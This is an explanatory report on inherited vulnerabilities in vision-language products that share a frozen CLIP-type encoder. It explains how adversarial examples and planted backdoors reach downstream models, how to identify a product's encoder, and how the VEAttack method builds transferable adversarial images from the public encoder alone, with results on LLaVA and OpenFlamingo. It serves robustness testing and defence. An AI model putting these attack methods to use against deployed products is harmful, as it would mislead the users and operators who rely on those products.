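# Inherited vulnerabilities when many applications share one frozen vision-language encoder

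## What a frozen vision encoder does and how its faults reach products

A vision encoder is the part of an AI model that turns an image into lists of numbers, which the later parts of the model use in place of the image. Training a good encoder takes hundreds of millions of images and a lot of computing power, so most developers who need one download it ready-made. The best-known encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Researchers also use the name loosely for later encoders of the same type. Here, "product" means any model or application that contains an encoder, from a research chatbot to a commercial image filter. Many developers keep the encoder frozen, which means they leave its weights (the numbers set during its original training) unchanged and train only the parts that come after it.

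An encoder that many products share can pass its faults to all of them. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, compared this to a flaw in a popular software library, which exposes every program that includes the library. The analogy is useful but loose, because a program either calls the faulty function or doesn't, whereas a product can use more or less of its encoder, and the extent of that use largely determines how much it inherits.

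### One image, step by step

A large vision-language model (LVLM) joins an encoder to a language model so that a user can ask questions about images. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, one of the simplest LVLMs. Much of the research on inherited faults uses LLaVA or its revised version, LLaVA-1.5.

Suppose a user sends LLaVA-1.5 a photograph of a dog on a lawn and asks what animal it shows. The software first pads the photograph to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels (*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, 2026). The encoder, a CLIP vision transformer called ViT-L/14, then cuts the image into squares 14 pixels on a side, which is what the 14 in its name refers to. This gives a 24 × 24 grid of 576 squares (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). The encoder turns each square into a vector, a list of 1,024 numbers. Its layers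 then mix information between squares, so the vector for a patch of fur can also carry information about the grass beside it. These 576 vectors are called patch tokens. The encoder also produces a class token, a single vector for the whole image, but large vision-language models typically rely on the patch tokens (Mei, Wang and colleagues, *VEAttack*, 2025).

The projector, a small trained network of two layers, then takes the patch tokens from the encoder's second-to-last layer. According to *OnceSelect* (2026), it converts each token from a list of 1,024 numbers into one of 4,096 to match the length of the vectors that the language model (here the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna) uses for pieces of text. The words of the question become vectors of the same length. The software places the converted patch tokens and the question in one sequence, and the language model generates its answer from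 that sequence one token at a time, as *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes.

The language model never receives the pixels. All it gets from this photograph is the 576 vectors, so if they describe the dog as a cat, it can't use the image to correct them. It may still produce the right answer from the question and general knowledge about what tends to appear on lawns.

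### How CLIP learned, and why developers freeze it

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 query terms and took up to 20,000 pairs for each term. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which are trained together, and each turns its input into a single vector.

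Training proceeds in batches of N pairs. For every image i and every caption j in the batch, the software computes s_ij, the cosine similarity of their two vectors, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction. That gives an N × N table in which only the N entries on the diagonal belong to real pairs. Each row then works as a multiple-choice question, namely which caption came with this image, and the penalty for row i is

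−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ],

where τ is a scaling factor that training also adjusts. Each column poses the reverse question, which image came with this caption, and the overall loss averages the two. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so every image had 32,767 wrong captions to compete with the right one. Nobody labelled anything by hand. The objective rewards the encoder for keeping whatever helps to tell captions apart, and gives it much less reason to keep details that captions rarely mention.

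The same similarity score lets developers use CLIP without a language model. To sort photographs into dogs and cats, a developer compares each image's vector with the vectors for "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picks the closer one. Such a classifier also counts as a product in this report, though it has no projector.

The first reason to freeze an encoder is that training one takes so much computation. The largest CLIP vision transformer took 12 days on 256 V100 graphics processors, or about 3,000 processor-days, not counting a further pass over the data at 336-pixel resolution. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained LLaVA-1.5 around the finished encoder in roughly 26 hours on eight A100s, or under nine processor-days. The A100 is faster than the V100, so the gap in computation is smaller than these figures suggest, but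 it is still very large.

Developers also freeze the encoder for fear of damaging it. In *BLIP-2*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) connect a frozen encoder to a frozen language model. They keep both frozen to save computation and to avoid "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of earlier abilities when new training overwrites the weights that held them. The worry is reasonable, since LLaVA-1.5 had about 1.2 million training examples, roughly 0.3% of CLIP's 400 million pairs. The original LLaVA recipe accordingly leaves the encoder frozen in both training stages. It trains the projector alone in the first and the projector and language model together in the second.

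Papers from 2026 give different impressions of how common freezing remains. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) calls serving as a frozen front end "a principal contemporary use" of vision-language encoders, and Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *EmbeddingGemma 2*, write that multimodal language models often keep their encoders frozen throughout training. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, say that developers build most current vision-language models by updating the encoder and language model together, though they themselves trained only a 50-million-parameter projector between a frozen encoder of about 400 million parameters and a frozen language model of 743 billion. Determining whether a particular product uses a frozen encoder therefore requires finding out how its developer trained the model.

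### The basic argument for inheritance

Write f for the shared encoder and h_i for everything that product i does afterwards: projector, language model, classifier, filter threshold. The product's answer to an image x is then h_i(f(x)). Now take two images, x and x′, for which the encoder's output is identical:

if f(x) = f(x′), then h_i(f(x)) = h_i(f(x′)) for every i.

This holds for any h_i, because a function returns the same output whenever it gets the same input. A language model that picks its words partly at random still draws them from the same probabilities if the question is also the same.

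In 2018, Wang and colleagues studied "student" image classifiers that reuse the first K layers of a public "teacher" model. They argued that if an altered image produces the same output at layer K as a target image, the student must give both images the same label, whatever its later weights, because each layer receives only the previous layer's output.

The developer cannot fix this with the usual ways of improving a product (more training examples, a better language model, safety training), because they all change h_i, and no change to h_i can separate two images that f has merged. An attacker also doesn't need h_i. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* treats this as the weakness of building on a public model, since attackers can usually get that model too. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, another research LVLM, both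 connect CLIP's frozen encoder to a language model, Vicuna in LLaVA and MPT in OpenFlamingo. Swapping one language model for the other would not separate two images that CLIP has merged.

Bommasani and colleagues warned that the defects of a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, "are inherited by all the adapted models downstream" (quoted in *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it*, 2025). That claim is too strong as a general rule.

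### Where the argument weakens

Exact equality almost never occurs. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker limited to slight changes will find it hard to reproduce another image's internal representation perfectly, so their attack minimizes the difference. Depending on h_i, the remaining difference may have no effect or may be magnified. Many attacks on LVLMs instead push f(x′) as far as possible from f(x), so that the product receives a wrong representation of the image, without trying to match any other image. The equality argument does not cover these attacks, although Mei and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much of such a disturbance survives a linear projector.

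Products also rely on different parts of the encoder's output. The dog-or-cat classifier above uses the class token, but two images with matching class tokens can still differ in their patch tokens, which LLaVA uses. BLIP-2 adds a trained module called a Q-Former after the encoder to condense 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers into 32 vectors of 768. Another LVLM, InternVL3.5, merges each block of four neighbouring patch tokens into one. Products also prepare images differently. One pads a photograph, another crops it, and LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, cuts a large image into several views and encodes each separately. The answer is more fully written as h_i(f(g_i(x))), where g_i is the product's own preparation, and the argument applies only if the two images still match after g_i.

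Finally, some developers retrain f, often for good reasons. *VLM4VLA* (2026), which adapts LVLMs to control robots, found that freezing the encoder lowered three models' scores by 21 to 42 points on one robot benchmark. Schechter Vera and colleagues got better results from their search model when they trained its encoder (an overall score of 52.3, compared with 48.2 when it was frozen). A retrained encoder is a new function, f_i, so the equality no longer applies to it. But f_i starts from f and may stay close to it. *Renofeation* (2020) found, in older image classifiers, that an attack designed for products with a retrained last layer also worked on products whose developers had retrained every layer. Developers who retrain f therefore have reason to test their product again, since it may still have inherited faults.

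### Three kinds of fault

**Adversarial examples** are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model misreads them. They exploit an encoder that nobody has tampered with. An attack is targeted if the attacker aims for a particular misreading and untargeted if any misreading will do.

The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an attack may change an image. Digital images usually store each pixel's red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and ε = 4/255 allows each of those values to move by at most 4. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 116 to 124. Schlarmann and colleagues write the condition as ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original image, z is the altered one, and ‖z − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. Wang and colleagues instead used a score of structural similarity, because they thought limits on pixel values poorly reflect the distortion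 people perceive. Attack results are not directly comparable if they use different budgets or measure the change differently.

A **backdoor** is a fault that someone plants deliberately. A backdoored encoder behaves normally on ordinary images, but a particular pattern, called the trigger, sets off hidden behaviour. An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering the training data, which is called poisoning, or by further training a finished encoder and publishing the result. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes how backdoors reach products when developers download a compromised encoder and freeze it to preserve its quality, which also preserves the backdoor.

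**Biases** can cause errors without an attacker at any stage. An encoder trained on captions from the web learns the web's associations and omissions, and it may describe some groups of people, places or objects less accurately than others. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) raises the possibility that such biases recur throughout a field that builds on one or a few foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) left open how far shared training data leads to uniform failures in adapted models, and noted that developers might remove a behaviour during adaptation. The equality argument helps least with bias, which usually appears as a difference in error rates over many images and seldom as two images with the same output.

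### What the attacker can get at

Descriptions of attacks usually state what the attacker knows. Mei and colleagues divide an LVLM's weights into those of the encoder, the projector and the language model. An attacker with **white-box** access has all of them and can calculate how changing any pixel would alter the final answer. An attacker with **grey-box** access, in their usage, has only the encoder's weights. An attacker with **black-box** access has none of the product's weights. Some black-box attackers send the product many trial images and learn from its answers. Others make an adversarial example on a public model, called the surrogate, and then try it on the product. If the example also works on the product, it has transferred.

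A frozen public encoder blurs these categories. A company may keep its projector, language model and instructions secret and regard the product as a black box, yet anyone can download and work on the encoder inside it. Wang and colleagues described the same position as white-box access to the teacher and black-box access to the student. If the company has retrained the encoder privately, the published version becomes a surrogate, probably a close one.

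All of this assumes that the attacker or tester knows which encoder the product uses. Wang and colleagues considered this a modest assumption in 2018 because providers such as Google Cloud ML named the teacher models in their official tutorials.

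## Finding out which encoder a product uses

A tester who has a product's weights can usually identify its encoder, but one who doesn't depends largely on what the vendor will disclose. It makes sense to run the easiest checks first, starting with the documentation, then file hashes, then the weights themselves, and finally the encoder's outputs.

### Reading the documentation

The technical report usually names the encoder. The configuration file, a text file that developers publish with the weights, gives its type and dimensions. Testers should read both for the exact model, because summaries in other papers can mislead. For example, *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) lists LLaVA among models that follow a general recipe of updating all parameters during instruction tuning, although it adds that implementations vary. However, the LLaVA-1.5 recipe never unfreezes the encoder, as *MobileCLIP2*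 (2025) confirms.

A model family's name is not enough to identify its encoder, because the encoder can change with model size or between releases. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) checked the reports and configuration files of four LVLM families and found that two change encoder with model size. The 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL use SigLIP2-Large, and the larger versions use SigLIP2-SO-400M. (SigLIP 2 is the successor to SigLIP, a Google encoder trained, as CLIP was, on image-caption pairs but with a different loss.) InternVL3.5 switches from a 300-million-parameter encoder to a 5.5-billion-parameter one for its two largest models. Between releases, Qwen's developers replaced the encoder they had trained from scratch for Qwen2.5-VL with SigLIP 2 in Qwen3-VL, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026).

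The dimensions in a configuration file can rule out a match but can't confirm one. SigLIP-SO-400M and SigLIP2-SO-400M both produce vectors of 1,152 numbers, so vector length can't distinguish them. The two sizes of another LVLM, Molmo 2, have the same SigLIP 2 configuration, but their encoder weights may differ.

The tester should also check how many encoders the product has and what each one does. *MoCHA* (2025) describes an LVLM with four frozen encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt), so a tester who stopped after finding CLIP would leave three untested. A tester could also wrongly assume that a product uses CLIP to encode images. A search for "CLIP" in the files of the robot-control model in *DINO-WAM* (2026) would find a match, but the model uses CLIP only to encode text. It encodes images with DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions.

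### Comparing files and weights

A hash is a short code that software computes from every byte of a file. If the hash of an encoder file matches that of a published encoder, the two files are almost certainly identical, and the tester can move on to the training record.

A hash mismatch proves very little. Many developers store the encoder in the same files as the language model, and those files can never match a file that holds the encoder alone. Repackaging also changes the hash. *Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct vision encoder and projector for Kornia* is a copy of the encoder from Kimi-VL, an LVLM by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rearranged for a computer-vision library. Every number in it is bit-for-bit identical to the original, but the repackagers split each combined attention matrix into three and reshaped the table of patch positions, so the file's hash would differ.

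When hashes differ, the tester extracts the encoder's weights, undoes any rearrangement of this kind, and compares the two encoders layer by layer. A simple measure for layer ℓ is

d_ℓ = ‖W′_ℓ − W_ℓ‖ / ‖W_ℓ‖,

where W_ℓ holds the published weights, W′_ℓ holds the product's weights, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. If d_ℓ is zero in every layer, the product contains an exact copy. Two unrelated weight matrices of similar size give a value near √2, or about 1.4. A value of 0.02 would strongly suggest that one encoder descends from the other. Zeros in the early layers and larger values in the late ones suggest that the developer retrained only part of the encoder.

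Small differences can come from rounding as well as retraining. Developers often round weights to fewer bits to save memory, which shifts almost every weight slightly. For example, Schechter Vera and colleagues released a version of their search model, EmbeddingGemma 2, with an 8-bit vision encoder. To separate the two causes, the tester can round the published encoder in the same way and see whether any difference remains.

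Comparing weights can also uncover a relationship that the names hide. Kimi-VL's encoder is called MoonViT, but Moonshot AI made it by further training SigLIP-SO-400M, according to *VTCBench* (2025). Similar names can also suggest a relationship between encoders that were trained separately. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for a later and much larger LVLM, lists its encoder as MoonViT-V2, with 401 million parameters. AI4Industry, a third party, extracted and republished that encoder, and its page, *MoonViT-V2*, describes the weights as trained from scratch, not from SigLIP. The encoder's vectors have 1,024 numbers, while SigLIP-SO-400M's have 1,152, so it can't be a lightly retrained copy of SigLIP-SO-400M.

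Some developers may conceal a model's origin. Huang, Tong and Chen (2026), in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, cite a public dispute over unauthorized copying involving the open LVLMs Llama-3-V and MiniCPM-V, and note that fine-tuning or pruning can make a copy look like independent work. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, assume that an attacker will leave the encoder alone because anyone could detect a change by comparing it with the released weights. Such a comparison would reveal a change, but it protects users only if somebody makes it.

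### Comparing outputs

Comparing weights can miss a copy, because anyone can reorder the units inside a layer and adjust the next layer to match. This leaves the encoder's outputs unchanged but makes the weights look unrelated. If the weights don't match but the tester still suspects a copy, the last check is to run both encoders on a fixed set of images and compare their outputs.

Both encoders must receive exactly the same pixels, since a different resizing method would change the outputs. The tester then takes the patch tokens from the layer that the product uses and computes the cosine similarity between the two vectors for each patch. This layer differs between products. LLaVA-1.5 uses the second-to-last, while a SigLIP version of the *DINO-WAM* robot model combines features from four layers. If the vectors have different numbers of dimensions, the tester can instead use centred kernel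 alignment, which measures whether two encoders treat the same pairs of images as similar.

No single similarity cut-off separates a copied encoder from a related or unrelated one. It is reasonable to measure known pairs first, such as an encoder and its rounded version, an encoder and a retrained descendant, and two encoders with separate origins. High similarity alone is weak evidence of copying. Lee and colleagues point to earlier research on the idea that separately trained models represent data more similarly as models and datasets grow.

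### Recording each stage of training

"Frozen" often describes only part of a model's training. *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that was frozen in the first of three stages and trained in the other two. In *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the encoder was frozen only during projector training. But the spatial-reasoning model in *Grounded 3D-Aware Spatial Vision-Language Modeling* (2026) has a SigLIP encoder that stays frozen in both the first stage and the second, which trains only the language model. The record therefore needs a separate entry for each stage.

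Some reports don't say whether the encoder was frozen, so the reader has to infer it. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) describes training the projector and language model jointly but doesn't mention training the SigLIP 2 encoder. It would be fair to record that encoder as "probably frozen".

A part described as trained can still contain weights that never changed. In *VectraYX-Vision-1B*, Santillana (2026) built a small LVLM for Spanish-speaking security analysts and found that 21% of the weight arrays set to train were unchanged after 300 steps, because the updates were too small to register in the 16-bit number format. Where the weights are available, comparing them with the originals gives better evidence than the training plan does.

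### Closed products

If the vendor publishes no weights, the tester has to ask which encoder and version the product uses, whether the vendor changed the encoder's weights and in which training stages, and whether images also pass through a second encoder. A vendor that won't release weights may still agree to run the layer comparison itself and share the results. If the vendor doesn't answer, the right entry is "unknown".

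Guessing from the product's behaviour is unreliable. Huang and colleagues assembled 154 variants of 19 LVLMs and tested how well various methods could tell a modified copy from an unrelated model. They scored each method by AUC, the probability that it ranks a true copy above an unrelated model, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Their own method, which needs access to the model's internals, reached 0.99. Three methods that see only a model's outputs scored between 0.56 and 0.77. With false alarms held to 1%, the best of these three caught 34% of copies, against 96% for the method with internal access. (The three were designed for text-only models, so better ones may follow.)

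Identifying the encoder alone is probably harder still. Even HuRef, which uses a model's weights, gave a similarity of 0.97 for Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which share a language model but have different encoders. "Unknown" therefore shouldn't count as evidence that a product has its own encoder.

### Encoders in fifteen products

The products below range from early research chatbots to robot controllers. HyperCLOVA X 32B Think, a Korean LVLM, adopts the architecture of Qwen2.5-VL's encoder, which does not by itself mean that the two encoders have any weights in common. Its developers trained the encoder throughout to give it Korean-centric abilities (*HyperCLOVA X 32B Think*, 2026). The robot policy in the last row comes from *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (2026), and the details for Qwen3-VL come from *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

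| Product | Encoder | Frozen or retrained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | Frozen in both stages | *MobileCLIP2* |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA ViT-G/14 | Frozen | Lee and colleagues (for the freezing) |
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP | Frozen | Schlarmann and colleagues |
| MoCHA | CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt | All four frozen | *MoCHA* |
| Gemma 3 | SigLIP, 417 million parameters | Frozen; same weights in all three sizes | *On the Limits of Scale* |
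| InternVL3.5 | InternViT-300M or InternViT-6B | Retrained | *On the Limits of Scale* |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Its developers' own | Trained from scratch | *Not All Error Yields to Scale* |
| Qwen3-VL | SigLIP2-Large or SigLIP2-SO-400M | Retrained | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT, from SigLIP-SO-400M | Retrained | *VTCBench* |
| Kimi K3 | MoonViT-V2 | Trained from scratch | AI4Industry |
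| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | Qwen2.5-VL's architecture | Trained throughout | *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* |
| VectraYX-Vision-1B | SigLIP-SO-400M; in a later version, Qwen2-VL-2B's encoder | Frozen | Santillana |
| EmbeddingGemma 2 (search) | The smaller Gemma 4 encoder | Retrained | Schechter Vera and colleagues |
| DINO-WAM (robot control) | DINOv2 | Frozen | *DINO-WAM* |
| Robot policy built on MiniCPM-V-4.6 | SigLIP2-400M | Retrained | *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* |

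Products other than chatbots also use encoders. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) tested 24 frozen encoders, including versions of CLIP and SigLIP, for detecting attempts to fool face recognition, with only a linear classifier added to each. An image filter can work the same way, with a threshold on the classifier's score.

An encoder used only to filter training data is harder to trace. A developer can use CLIP to score image-caption pairs, discard those that match poorly, and train a new model on the rest. The finished product doesn't contain CLIP's weights, so the file checks won't find them, but CLIP's biases may still have shaped the data. The record should list encoders used to prepare data separately from those that process users' images.

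### How common freezing is now

Freezing the encoder is still common in 2026, though several of the best-known general-purpose LVLMs retrain theirs. According to *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, the usual recipe is to start with an existing encoder, freeze it while the projector learns, and then train everything. Google's Gemma models are an exception. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses Gemma 3 as its example of a "pure" SigLIP encoder, and Schechter Vera and colleagues list Gemma 4 among the models whose encoders stay frozen throughout training.

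Smaller and more specialized projects often freeze the encoder. In August 2026, Santillana did so partly because it halved the memory needed for activations, the intermediate results of the computation. In October, Yang and colleagues used a frozen encoder, a frozen language model and a trainable projector in their main setting. The navigation model in *Anticipate Before Acting* (2026) learns to predict the visual features of future scenes, and its developers froze both SigLIP and the projector so that those features would not shift during training.

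Evidence on how much freezing an encoder hurts performance is mixed. When Schechter Vera and colleagues trained their search model's encoder, the image score rose from 44.4 to 50.1, but the score on visual documents rose only from 60.6 to 62.3. The same model's audio encoder is an exact, frozen copy of Gemma 4's, so a product can retrain one encoder and inherit another unchanged. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) compared two robot models that differed only in whether the encoder was frozen, and the frozen one scored 38% to 49% lower on a measure meant to predict a robot's success. But in *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026), further training of Qwen3-VL-8B led to almost the same average score with the encoder frozen throughout (68.6%) as with it trainable (68.4%).

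That last result matters here because many developers start from a finished LVLM. If they gain little by retraining its encoder, they may well leave it unchanged, and their products will then share Qwen's version of SigLIP 2 rather than Google's original. Santillana has already reused the encoder from Qwen2-VL-2B, and Lee and colleagues have connected Kimi K2.6's frozen encoder to seven different language models. A tester's reference encoders should therefore include those inside popular LVLMs as well as those published separately.

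### How concentrated use is

Public download counts show that CLIP is very widely used, but they only roughly indicate how many products depend on it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads made between June 2020 and August 2025 from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. One version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, accounted for 2.1% of downloads across all kinds of model, the fourth-highest share.

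This figure could be too high or too low. Automated software repeatedly downloads old models that nobody is using, so Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day, and only within a year of a model's creation. This removes much of the false traffic, but it also excludes every real download of CLIP after its first year on the site. Some people who download CLIP want only its text encoder. Downloading Gemma 3 includes a copy of SigLIP but doesn't add to SigLIP's count.

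Counting models has similar problems. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, found 2.67 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in February 2026. Of the 967,002 that were at least six months old and at least 300 mebibytes in size, only 7% had two or more likes, so a count of repositories built on an encoder would include many that few people use. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) drew family trees for 1.86 million models from the site's records of which model came from which. These trees are useful for finding an encoder's descendants, but they can miss a parent that the uploader never declared. Sampling products in use and identifying the encoder in each would give a better estimate of concentration.

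## Testing products that share an encoder with adversarial images

A tester who knows which encoder a product uses can measure how badly the product fails when someone attacks that encoder. The tester makes an adversarial image using only the public encoder, then submits it as an ordinary user would to each product that uses the encoder. The tester doesn't need gradients from the products' projectors or language models (a gradient shows how changing each pixel would change an output). If several products handle the original image well but all fail on the altered one, the shared encoder is the most likely cause.

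### Making the image

Write f(x) for the patch tokens that the encoder produces from image x, and δ for the change to the pixels. Mei and colleagues, who named their method VEAttack, look for the δ that solves

minimize cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The cosine similarity between the clean and perturbed patch tokens starts at 1, and the search lowers it as far as possible while keeping each pixel's change within the perturbation budget. The formula doesn't use captions, questions or correct answers, so the same image can be used for every task.

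The search uses projected gradient descent, a standard method. At each step, the software calculates how changing each pixel value would affect the cosine, moves every value slightly in the direction that lowers it, and limits each value's total change from the original to ε. The search has to start from a very slightly noisy copy because the cosine is at its maximum at the original image, where the gradient is zero. Mei and colleagues took 100 steps of 1/255 each, though ten steps were enough to cut performance by 84.4%. Leaving out the language model let them attack a full captioning dataset in 8.5 hours, compared with an estimated 41.9 hours for a strong attack that used all of LLaVA-1.5's weights.

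Each product then prepares the image in its own way, and resizing or cropping can undo some of the change. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) separates two conditions for an attack built on a surrogate to succeed. The image must alter the output of the product's own encoder, and that altered output must change the product's answer. When the surrogate and the product's encoder are identical, only image preparation can prevent the change in the encoder's output. A tester with access to the encoder should therefore recompute the cosine after the product's own preparation. If it has returned to nearly 1, the tester can't learn anything about the rest of the product from a correct answer.

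### Why the change reaches the language model

A projector could in principle cancel the change before the language model receives it. Mei and colleagues prove that a linear projector of the right shape can't. Let Z hold the clean patch tokens, one per row, and let ΔZ be the change that the attack makes to them. A linear projector multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W, so the language model receives ZW for the clean image and (Z + ΔZ)W for the altered one. The difference between the two is ΔZ·W, and

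‖ΔZ·W‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖ΔZ‖,

where ‖·‖ measures overall size, as it did when comparing weights. The smallest singular value of W, written σ_min(W), is the least by which W can stretch any vector. Every row of ΔZ comes out at least σ_min(W) times as long as it went in, so the whole matrix does too.

LLaVA's projector maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096, which is enough room to keep every direction distinct, so σ_min(W) can be greater than zero. Mei and colleagues measured it at about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Suppose an attack rotates one patch token by 60 degrees. Since sin 60° is about 0.87, the new vector, whatever its length, differs from the original by at least 0.87 times the original's length. After projection, the two still differ by at least 0.597 × 0.87, or about 0.52, times that length.

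Whether 0.52 is a large change depends on how much W stretches the clean token. If W made the clean token, say, ten times longer, the guaranteed change would be only about 5% of the projected token, which might make no difference to the answer. The bound is therefore weak when σ_min(W) is much smaller than W's other singular values. It guarantees nothing when σ_min(W) is zero, because W then erases some changes completely. This is true of any linear projector that outputs fewer numbers per token than it takes in. The proof applies to the original LLaVA, which had a single linear layer, but not to nonlinear connectors such as BLIP-2's Q-Former. Strictly, it also doesn't cover LLaVA-1.5, whose projector has a nonlinear function between its two layers.

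The bound also covers only how much the language model's input changes, and a language model can still give the right answer when its input is badly distorted. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe 200 photographs as "A coconut." They tracked the rank of the word "coconut" among the model's 152,064 possible tokens. Just after the projector, the attack had moved the word up by thousands of places, whether or not the attack later worked on the image. By the language model's last layer, the word ranked 1,580 places lower for the images on which the attack failed than for their clean versions.

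Arokiaraj and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on the language model, but their evidence is thin. They tested one model with one target phrase, their measurements are correlational, and they classified images as susceptible or resistant partly by how well the encoder stage of the attack had worked. The experiment does show that a large change after the projector does not guarantee the answer an attacker wants, so a tester has to run the whole product and read its output.

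### Patch tokens or class token

Some earlier attacks on CLIP targeted the class token. Mei and colleagues argue that this is inefficient against an LVLM, which reads the patch tokens. According to their second proposition, such an attack disturbs the patch tokens at most about 3/√n times as much as the class token, where n is the number of patch tokens. The 224-pixel version of ViT-L/14 has 256 patch tokens, so the limit is 3/16, or about 19%. The class token draws a little information from every patch, so an attack aimed at it has only a small effect on each one.

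The derivation depends on strong simplifications. It assumes that one layer is representative of the whole encoder, that the class token draws almost equally on every patch, and that one of the layer's weight matrices stretches vectors by a factor close to 1. Mei and colleagues measured that factor at 1.23, which would raise the limit from 19% to about 25%. The last step of the proof also compares lower bounds on the two disturbances rather than the disturbances themselves.

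Their experiment is better evidence. On LLaVA-1.5-7B at ε = 4/255, attacking only the class token reduced the captioning score from 115.5 CIDEr to 25.5. Attacking only the patch tokens reduced it to 7.1, and attacking both reduced it to 10.5. The choice of measure made an even bigger difference. When the search maximized the Euclidean distance between clean and altered patch tokens instead of the angle between them, the score fell only to 39.6. A tester who tried only that version would have thought LLaVA much more robust than it is.

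It makes sense to attack the class token when testing a product that reads it, such as a simple image filter. Attacks on the patch tokens can affect these products too. When Mei and colleagues used CLIP itself to match images to their captions, their patch-token attack kept the right caption out of the top ten results for 99.2% of the images.

### Three products with the same encoder

The main VEAttack experiment covered OpenFlamingo-9B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5, all of which use CLIP ViT-L/14. OpenFlamingo has a different language model and, unlike LLaVA, feeds the image to it through extra attention layers. The table gives each product's score on clean images, then on images attacked at ε = 4/255.

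| Test | OpenFlamingo-9B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Fall in the average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 79.7 → 3.7 | 115.5 → 7.1 | 119.2 → 6.5 | 94.5% |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 60.1 → 3.2 | 77.5 → 6.3 | 77.1 → 5.7 | 92.9% |
| TextVQA, questions about writing in images (accuracy) | 23.8 → 5.7 | 37.1 → 10.1 | 39.0 → 8.6 | 75.7% |
| VQAv2, general questions about images (accuracy) | 48.5 → 32.8 | 74.5 → 38.4 | 75.6 → 37.6 | 45.2% |
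| POPE, whether a named object is present (F1) | 65.7 → 59.6 | 84.5 → 42.8 | 84.1 → 44.7 | 37.3% |

Captioning collapses in all three products. On COCO, the average score falls from 104.8 to 5.8, so the captions have almost nothing in common with the ones people wrote. The larger LLaVA does no better than the smaller one, as expected if the damage happens before the language model receives any input.

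The same altered images also work across tasks, which attacks made with full access to a product often don't. Mei and colleagues used all of LLaVA-1.5-7B's weights to make images that would spoil its answers on VQAv2, then asked it to caption them. It still scored 58.5 CIDEr, about half its score on unaltered images, compared with 7.1 on the encoder-only images. An attack built around one question can exploit how the language model handles that question, and it loses much of that advantage when the task changes.

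### Images made on one product and tried on another

Schlarmann and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that adversarial images made for one product can also work on another with the same CLIP encoder. They made the images using gradients from the whole LVLM, not just its encoder. They attacked OpenFlamingo on COCO captioning at ε = 4/255 and tested the images on LLaVA-1.5-7B, then did the same in the other direction.

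LLaVA scored 115.5 CIDEr on clean images and 25.5 on adversarial images made against OpenFlamingo, a drop of 90.0 points, or 78%. OpenFlamingo scored 79.7 on clean images and 8.3 on adversarial images made against LLaVA, a drop of 71.4 points, or 90%. Neither attack used any information about the language model of the product being tested.

These percentages are approximate, because Schlarmann and colleagues took the clean scores from all available images and the attacked scores from 500 chosen at random. The 500 may have been slightly easier than the rest. LLaVA with a robust encoder scored 115.9 on the transferred images, six points above its clean score of 109.9, and OpenFlamingo showed a similar gap. Adding six points to the original LLaVA's clean score would change its fall from 78% to 79%, so the mismatch hardly matters here, but it could matter a lot in a test where the product loses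 only five or ten points. Mei and colleagues sampled their images in the same way, so the small falls in their table need the same caution. Testers can avoid the problem by scoring the clean and altered versions of the same images.

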